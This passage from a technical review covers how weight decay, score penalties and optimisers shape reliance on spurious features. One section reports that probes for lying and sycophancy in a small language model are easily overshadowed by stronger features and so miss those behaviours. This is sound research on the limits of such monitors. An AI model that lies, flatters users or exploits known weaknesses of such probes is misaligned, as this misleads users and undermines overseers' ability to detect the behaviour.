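Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the groups are not balanced. They first hypothesised that, during training, a network compresses all the examples of a class towards one point, whose position depends mostly on the majority groups. Held-out examples would not be compressed this way, so gradient descent on them might reach a max-margin classifier that ignores the spurious feature.

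Their experiments did not support this. On four benchmarks, the compression didn't seem to occur within the usual length of training. The retrained layer approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly, as the 1/log t rate of Soudry and colleagues would suggest, and the smallest margin poorly predicted accuracy on the groups. Retraining gave a large improvement over standard training when the held-out set had a better balance of groups than the training set, and no improvement when the balance was the same. Hill and colleagues conclude that methods without group labels mostly succeed by balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the original network got wrong.

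Whitening can still improve a probe trained on balanced data. Holstege and colleagues refitted DFR with an L2 penalty and found that whitening improved its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. They attribute the difference between datasets to the CelebA and MultiNLI probes already being much less simple before whitening. The small number of Waterbirds examples may also be a reason, because the penalty strongly affects the weights when there are few examples. The held-out pictures included only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample could contain at most 52 pictures.

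They found the same pattern for a method that gives more weight to examples that were difficult for the network. For a third method, which removes activations that tend to be large on misclassified examples, whitening lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

### Penalising scores instead of weights

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analyse penalties on the scores of a linear classifier, like the one that Puli and colleagues added to the logistic loss. A simple version gives an example with signed score m the loss

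(1 − α) log(1 + exp(−m)) + αm²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Unlike logistic loss alone, this loss has a lowest point, at about m = 1.1 when α = 0.1. Training therefore tries to gather all the signed scores around that value instead of pushing them ever higher. Label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence, belongs to the same family.

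Suppose the signed scores follow a Gaussian distribution. Scaling all the weights changes the mean and the standard deviation of the scores in the same proportion, so the ratio between them depends only on the direction of the weights. For a given mean, a wider spread always raises the average loss, because the loss curves upwards. The best direction is therefore the one with the smallest standard deviation relative to the mean. Multiplying each example's inputs by its label, and writing μ for the average of the results and Σ for their covariance matrix, gives this direction as

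w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier from 1936. The result also holds for any data distribution if the loss is quadratic and there are more examples than inputs. Most losses of this kind are nearly quadratic near their minimum, so Beck and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately once the scores are close to that minimum.

A very strong L2 penalty instead gives weights proportional to μ, ignoring Σ. The difference is large in the artificial data that Holstege and colleagues used. Noise inputs aside, the average signed value is 1 for the core input and 4 for the spurious input, which is ±5 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. With weights proportional to μ, the spurious input's contribution to a score is 20 times as large as the core input's.

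Fisher's discriminant divides each average by the corresponding variance, which is 0.01 for the core input and 9.25 for the spurious one. The spurious input's variance is much larger because the exceptions spread out its signed values. After the division, the core input's contribution is 46 times as large as the spurious input's. Whitening gives the same ratio. For a linear probe with centred inputs, a penalty on the squared scores is equivalent to an L2 penalty after whitening. Researchers call the penalty on squared scores spectral decoupling when they apply it to whole networks.

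Penalty strength also has less effect on how the weights are divided than it does in ridge regression. In simulations by Beck and colleagues, the direction of the weights changed abruptly as soon as the penalty strength α rose above zero, then stayed nearly constant while their size kept changing. The direction was steadiest when the noise was close to Gaussian.

Penalising scores can also reduce the number of examples that a classifier needs. If the signal itself contains no noise, one example per input is enough to find the right direction, compared with two for logistic regression without a penalty. These results concern ordinary accuracy on noisy data, so applying them to spurious features is an extrapolation. It also depends on having some examples in which the spurious feature disagrees with the label. If the spurious input in the example above always agreed with the label, its variance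 would fall to 0.25, and both inputs would contribute equally to Fisher's discriminant.

### When two features always agree

In 2026, researchers studied this last case in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. In one test, every training passage was either Spanish computer code or English prose. A classifier can separate these by language or by whether they contain code, and the labels fit both equally well. The researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features predict opposite labels.

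The comparison covered 37 features, including language, emotional tone, lying and the presence of a particular emoji. These gave 663 usable pairs. Each pair could go together in two ways, such as Spanish with code or Spanish with prose, which made 1,326 contests. Other language models wrote the passages and checked that each had the intended features. The probe used the model's activations averaged over all the words in each passage.

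A single number per feature, its strength, predicted most outcomes. Strength works like a chess rating, in that the difference between two features' strengths predicts how decisively the probe follows one over the other. When the researchers estimated the strengths without using a given pair, they could still predict which of the two features the probe would follow 96.5% of the time. If the probe followed one feature over a second, and the second over a third, it also followed the first over the third in 99.7% of cases.

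Such an orderly ranking is what one would expect from a strong L2 penalty. Let a be the difference in average activation between Spanish and English passages, and b the difference between code and prose. If the two effects simply add up, Spanish code lies on average at (a + b)/2 from the overall centre and English prose at −(a + b)/2. A very strong L2 penalty makes the probe's weights proportional to the difference between the class averages, a + b. Spanish prose lies at (a − b)/2, so its average score is proportional to

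(a + b)·(a − b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2

The a·b terms cancel, even when the two directions overlap. The probe labels Spanish prose "Spanish" if language moves the average activations further than code does, and "prose" otherwise. It gives weight to both features, but when they conflict, the larger one determines the label, as in the toy classifier of cows and camels.

The measured strengths mostly followed this rule. A feature's effect on the average activations predicted its strength well, even for unusual features such as text in capital letters. The rule is approximate because the effects of two features don't add up perfectly and the probe's penalty was strong but finite. With a weaker penalty or after whitening, the variation within each class would also matter, and a feature that moves the activations far but unevenly could lose its advantage.

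Language and leetspeak (spelling that replaces letters with digits) were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and a model's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for probes meant to detect such behaviour. If every sycophantic reply in the training data answers a user seeking reassurance, the probe may learn to recognise those users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else. More examples with the same flaw would not help. The ranking was almost identical in four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, so a different model would probably not help much either.

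Counterexamples helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. In another test, the researchers added one whole kind of conflicting passage to the training data and labelled it by the weaker feature. The probes then got the remaining kind right in 69% of pairs. Most failures involved lying and other safety-related features that were paired with much stronger ones.

The researchers report that AI agents carried out most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail, although the researchers checked the designs and some of the results. They thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, and gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They were most concerned about the generated passages, of which they had read only a sample. The derivation above doesn't depend on those passages, but the ranking of particular features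 does.

Training the whole language model on the same passages gave a different ranking. Strengths again predicted the winner, in 92.4% of pairs, but their rank correlation with the probe's strengths was only 0.63. Short inserted phrases and symbols, which barely change the average activations, were much stronger in the fully trained models than in the probe. An instruction that named the intended feature usually moved these models towards it but had little effect on the probe. Making the losing feature more pronounced, for example by turning every sentence into an obvious lie, shifted the fully trained models by 3.7 units of log-odds on average and the probe by 0.22. Training the whole network can change the activations, which a probe has to take as they are.

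## Weight decay in networks trained end to end

A linear probe is trained on fixed activations, but when the whole network is trained, every layer changes, and an input's effect on the output depends on products of weights from different layers. Weight decay shrinks the individual weights, which isn't the same as putting an L2 penalty on their products. Depending on how the weights are connected, it can favour either spreading weight across correlated features or selecting only some of them.

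### When two weights multiply

In the smallest case, an input's effective weight w is the product of two trained weights, u and v, and the penalty is u² + v². Since (|u| − |v|)² is never negative,

u² + v² ≥ 2|u||v| = 2|w|

The two sides are equal when |u| = |v|. The lowest penalty for a given w is therefore 2|w|, which is an L1 penalty. For w = 0.5, two factors of 0.71 have a penalty of 1, while factors of 1 and 0.5 have a penalty of 1.25.

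*Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (2016) uses this fact to fit the lasso with L2 penalties. It proves that every local minimum of the two-factor problem gives a lasso solution. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same equivalence for a simple two-layer network in which each input has its own pair of weights.

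Suppose the two near-copies, x₁ and x₂, are each multiplied by their own pair of weights, so that each input's effective weight is the product of its pair. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 on the four weights then acts like a lasso penalty of strength 0.2 on the two effective weights, giving x₁ an effective weight of 0.50 and x₂ a weight of 0. Ridge on the same inputs always gave x₂ some weight.

Longer chains of weights more strongly favour selecting one feature over spreading weight across several. If L weights multiply along each path, the lowest L2 penalty for an effective weight w is L|w|^(2/L). *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) derives a penalty with the same exponent for networks made of parallel subnetworks. The table compares two ways of dividing a total weight of 1 between two exact copies of an input.

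| Weights multiplied along each path | Penalty with all the weight on one copy | Penalty with half on each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 |

One layer favours sharing, two layers are neutral, and three favour putting all the weight on one copy.

But all of this requires a separate path for each input, and in an ordinary fully connected network every input feeds every hidden unit. If such a network has two layers and no activation function, its output is still a weighted sum of the inputs. A single hidden unit with input weights a and output weight v gives the inputs effective weights w = va. The lowest penalty for a given w is 2|v|‖a‖ = 2‖w‖, and adding more units can't reduce it.

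Training therefore still favours effective weights with a small L2 norm. The network would share weight between near-copies, and in the 1-against-100 example the weak inputs would again supply 80% of the score.

### Selecting neurons and spreading within them

Most networks apply an activation function between layers. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A two-layer ReLU network with a single output computes

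f(x) = v₁·ReLU(a₁·x) + v₂·ReLU(a₂·x) + …

with one term for each hidden neuron. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number doesn't change the output. The earlier argument then applies to each neuron, and its lowest penalty is 2|v|‖a‖.

*Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) identifies the sum of these terms as a group lasso, a penalty that tends to set all the weights in a group to zero together. Each group here is one neuron's weights, so weight decay can limit the number of active neurons. But the penalty on each remaining neuron's input weights is still an L2 norm, which favours spreading weight across correlated inputs.

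The result assumes that the activation function scales with its input, as ReLU does, and that the penalty applies equally to both layers. It also describes the minimum of the penalised loss, which training may not reach. *PathProx* (2022) says that gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces the sparse solutions that theory predicts, and proposes a different algorithm to find them. But *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments in which long training with weight decay left fewer active neurons.

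Neurons can also become redundant without disappearing. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons on four points from a simple curve. The network fitted the points within about 450 passes through the data, when its neurons' directions were still widely scattered. The neurons shrank, and their sizes had nearly stabilised by pass 16,000. By pass 80,000 their directions had gathered into tight groups, and the learned curve closely matched the true one. Neurons with the same direction compute the same feature up to scale, so a wide network in this state behaves like a narrow one.

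In their explanation, weight decay prevents a perfect fit and, like ridge, leaves errors that are still related to the inputs. Each neuron turns towards a direction in which its output would best reduce these errors. As the weights shrink, the errors grow and the pull towards that direction becomes stronger. The analysis covers networks with a single input and relies on assumptions based partly on the researchers' experiments.

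They also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, on a task that combined pairs of symbols. With a weight decay of 0.8, it was substantially more accurate on combinations left out of training than with no decay. However, the task contained no spurious feature.

### Neurons that average clusters

A network with fewer active neurons can still rely on just as many features, because one neuron can combine many. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied data with d inputs that form k clusters. The cluster centres all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each example is a cluster centre plus noise, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes.

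A robust network for these data has one neuron per cluster. A negative constant keeps each neuron inactive unless the example is close to that neuron's cluster centre. Another solution has two neurons, one for the sum of the positive centres and one for the sum of the negative centres.

With 100 clusters, half in each class, and 10,000 input dimensions, the cluster centres have length 100. If we ignore the noise and assume the centres are exactly perpendicular, an example must move at least 50 to change the robust network's prediction, but only 10 to reach the averaging network's boundary. The move of 10 slightly reduces the example's match with its own class and increases its match with all 50 centres of the other class. With d input dimensions and k clusters, the distance to the averaging network's boundary is √(d/k).

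The averaging network has much smaller weights. It can give every centre a signed score of 1 with an L2 penalty as low as 0.28, while a network with a separate neuron for each cluster needs a penalty of 2.0, even without the negative constants that make it robust. So in this case the bias towards few neurons also favours averaging.

Frei and colleagues prove that training reaches such a fragile network even without explicit weight decay. Once gradient descent with very small steps brings the logistic loss low enough, the weights converge in direction to a solution of the first-order conditions for maximising the margin relative to the L2 norm of all the network's weights. Every such solution classifies new examples well, but if both classes contain a fair share of the clusters, changing each example by order √(d/k) reverses nearly all the predictions. The same change, apart from its sign,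 works for every example. The theorem holds for networks of any width, but only if the number of clusters and the overlap between their centres are limited.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyse the training process. They assume that training starts from very small weights and changes only the first layer, and that the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular. They prove that every neuron's weights then come close to an equal sum of all the centres in its class. The proof requires the number of inputs, d, to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters.

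Li and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern under milder conditions. With 10 clusters and 3,072 inputs, the neurons for each class aligned about equally with all five of its clusters. They then merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained a small two-layer network on the activations of an image network. The small network's neurons again averaged the original classes.

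Training on the original ten labels largely removed the averaging. Li and colleagues prove that a network trained to identify each input's cluster learns a separate direction for each cluster and withstands input changes of order √d. Image networks trained from scratch on ten labels were also more robust than those trained on two, on CIFAR-10 and when separating odd from even handwritten digits. Finer labels don't guarantee robustness, because some networks that identify every cluster correctly are still fragile.

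Averaging two thermometers helped because both measured the same temperature. In the cluster data, each example contains only one cluster's feature, so the other centres in the sum add no second measurement of it and make the score sensitive to irrelevant changes. However, the theorems and robustness tests concern worst-case changes, and a natural distribution shift may be quite different.

### When one feature stops others from being learned

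A network can also fail because it uses too few features. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) describes how a quickly learned feature can prevent a network from learning others. Once that feature has given the training examples high signed scores, those examples contribute very little to the gradient of the logistic loss, which leaves little gradient for learning other features.

The effect already appears in a linear model with weight decay. Suppose two features always agree with the label, one with values of ±1 and the other with values of ±s. With the average logistic loss and λ = 0.05, the first feature contributes 1.63 to each signed score when used alone. Adding the second feature reduces this contribution to 1.06 at s = 1, 0.34 at s = 3 and 0.05 at s = 10.

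These contributions are proportional to the squares of the features' sizes, as in the 1-against-100 example. There, a hundred weak inputs could together contribute more to the score than a strong one, but a single weak input contributes very little.

Pezeshki and colleagues say gradient starvation occurs when strengthening one feature lowers the network's final response to another. They prove that this happens with two partly overlapping features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model. Their loss includes an L2 penalty, so weight decay doesn't prevent the problem.

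In a small demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units was trained on two curved groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network relied on one coordinate, even though its boundary then passed very close to some points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam all failed to restore the curved boundary.

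Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the L2 penalty on weights with a penalty on squared scores, like the one that Puli and colleagues used. It pulls all the signed scores towards the same value. If the network is flexible enough to bring them all to that value, a strong feature can no longer push some scores far above the rest. Training then favours using other features for examples on which the strong one gives the wrong score. In the two-feature example, though, the features always agree, so spectral decoupling wouldn't change their relative contributions under gradient descent from zero weights.

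Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on the task of separating coloured digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the source, but in only 10% of the test images. Standard training reached 23.7% test accuracy, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%, close to the 75% maximum possible with the noisy labels.

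The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned colour. On images that contained colour but no digit, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as after standard training. However, its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape of the digit could override them.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The penalty used on CelebA pulled the outputs towards a chosen target instead of zero and had four adjustable settings. For the coloured digits, the researchers used the test environment to choose every method's settings, and they warn that this isn't possible in general. The results therefore show what penalising outputs can achieve with good settings, which may be hard to find without examples from after the shift.

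Using more features helped with the coloured digits because the neglected feature, shape, was the core one. If the quickly learned feature were core and the neglected ones spurious, starvation would keep the network from relying on the spurious ones. Pezeshki and colleagues also note that starvation can reduce overfitting when the dominant feature remains reliable.

### AdamW and the L2 penalty

Weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) explain that Adam divides the L2 penalty's gradient by the same measure, so weights with large gradients shrink less. Suppose the loss gradients for two weights are typically 1 and 0.01, and the penalty adds 0.001 to each. Adam then shrinks the second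 weight about a hundred times as fast as the first.

Their alternative, AdamW, applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, shrinking every weight by the same fraction whatever its gradient. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, show that if AdamW converges when it uses all the training data at every step, it satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with each weight constrained to lie between −1/λ and 1/λ. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) gives a similar description but notes that its analysis can't establish that AdamW converges.

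Limiting the largest weight can spread weight even more than an L2 penalty does. In the 1-against-100 example, the smallest limit that allows a score of 1 is 1/21, with every weight at the limit. The weak inputs then supply 95% of the score, compared with 80% with an L2 penalty and none with an L1 penalty.

In *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, Ortega (2026) tested how AdamW and L2 regularisation are affected by the number of inputs that carry a spurious feature. A small network with 64 hidden units had to distinguish the handwritten digit 0 from 1 and 2. An extra block of 196 inputs contained a signal that agreed with the label for 95% of training images. Ortega placed this signal on either four of these inputs or all 196, keeping its L2 norm the same. The four-input signal resembles a coloured patch in the corner of an image, and the 196-input signal resembles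 a faint tint.

The table gives accuracy when the signal always pointed to the wrong class. Ortega adjusted the penalties so that all the networks had the same training loss, and averaged the results over ten runs. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches of examples.

| Training method | Signal on 4 inputs | Signal on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with L2 penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% |
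| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |
| SGD with a limit on each weight | 76.4% | 20.8% |

SGD with an L2 penalty gives the same result in both cases because it is rotationally invariant and one signal is a rotation of the other. The effect of a limit on individual weights, however, depends on how many inputs the signal occupies. If no weight can exceed B, a neuron's alignment with the signal can't exceed 2B when the signal occupies four inputs, but it can reach 14B when the signal occupies 196. AdamW's advantage became a disadvantage somewhere between 9 and 25 inputs.

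The effect also depends on how strong and reliable the signal is. The disadvantage on 196 inputs disappeared when the signal was twice as strong. When the signal agreed with the label in only 80% or 90% of training images, the differences at the same training loss shrank to at most 9 percentage points. Ortega also tried AdamW decay strengths as high as 60. At a more common setting of 0.1, the theoretical limit on each weight would be 10, which most networks' weights never approach. In a deep network, the limit would also apply to every layer's weights, so how a signal is arranged over the pixels might matter less.

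Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rich and the Simple* that networks trained with Adam learn a wider range of features than those trained with SGD and resist spurious features better. The paper left open the effect of weight decay. Ortega's results suggest that, for AdamW, this effect depends partly on how the spurious feature is arranged.

### Varying weight decay in image networks

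In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) varied AdamW's weight decay. They assigned each CIFAR-10 class its own border colour. The colour matched the class in 95% of the training images, and they tested the networks on images without borders. They also trained networks to recognise smiles in CelebA, with blond hair as the spurious feature.

| Network and measure | Decay of 0.01 or less | Decay of 0.05 to 0.3 | Decay of 0.5 to 1 |
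|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 without borders | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation, same test | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, same test | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Six-layer network, CelebA worst group | 89.1% | 88.0% | 87.0% |

Moderate decay gave the best result for both versions of ResNet-18, an image network, but weak decay was better for the smaller network. On Waterbirds, the smaller network's worst-group accuracy was between 7% and 9% at every strength tested, from 0.0001 to 1. The ResNet comparison used one random seed and the CelebA comparison only two, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Accuracy without borders also falls when a network learns less overall, so it is an imperfect measure of how much the network relies on the borders.

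Truong and Truong explain the gains by assuming that a network using the spurious feature has larger weights than one using the core feature. Weight decay would then slowly move the network towards the core feature. But elsewhere in their paper they state the opposite ordering, which holds in several of the cases above. In the 1-against-100 example, the solution that draws most of its score from spurious inputs has the smallest L2 norm.

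Changing the training data had a larger effect than changing the decay. At a decay of 0.1, the smaller network's accuracy on images without borders was 78.2% when the border colour was correct half the time in training and 58.5% when it was correct 95% of the time. When the colour was always correct, accuracy fell to 10.2%, about the same as guessing. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves a similar result for a simpler task, where the spurious feature always dominates if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

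The effect of weight decay also depends on the rest of the training method. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) trained image networks with masks that marked which parts of an image to ignore. For four of the methods tested, accuracy depended on weight decay but not on the share of images that had masks. Another method failed without any masks, whatever the weight decay. In *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026), stronger decay increased the advantage of a method that emphasised newly labelled, informative examples. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that a strong penalty helped group DRO but harmed standard training.

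Even for a single method, the best weight decay can depend on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. *Rank2Replace* (2026) raised weight decay from 0 to 0.1 while training with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy rose from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but fell from 58.3% to 49.3% at 0.001. For invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with the cow-and-camel example, the same increase at the higher learning rate raised worst-group accuracy from 51.1% to 60.5%.

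### Evidence from language models

Experiments on small Transformers also give mixed results. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models on sequences of symbols that several rules could classify correctly. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer models learned a rule based on the first symbol, which was right for only about 55% of out-of-distribution sequences. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned to check whether the symbols occurred in equal numbers. Two-layer models also reached high out-of-distribution accuracy more reliably with weight decay.

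*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained small Transformers to determine whether the sum of a sequence was odd or even, in a task where a simpler feature usually gave the answer. With a weight decay of 0.4, 21 of 30 runs of one two-layer model met the threshold for having learned the general rule. Later in training, 15 of those 21 fell almost to the accuracy of the simpler feature, while the other six kept the general solution. A single test during training could therefore have made the model look more reliable than it eventually was.

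There is little direct evidence on large language models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Models with larger decay gained more from later training on specific tasks, and some that had performed worse after pretraining performed better after this later training. A linear classifier could also separate the activations of models with larger decay more easily. These are measures of how well a model adapts to new tasks, so a model could improve on all of them and still depend on a spurious feature in its new training data.
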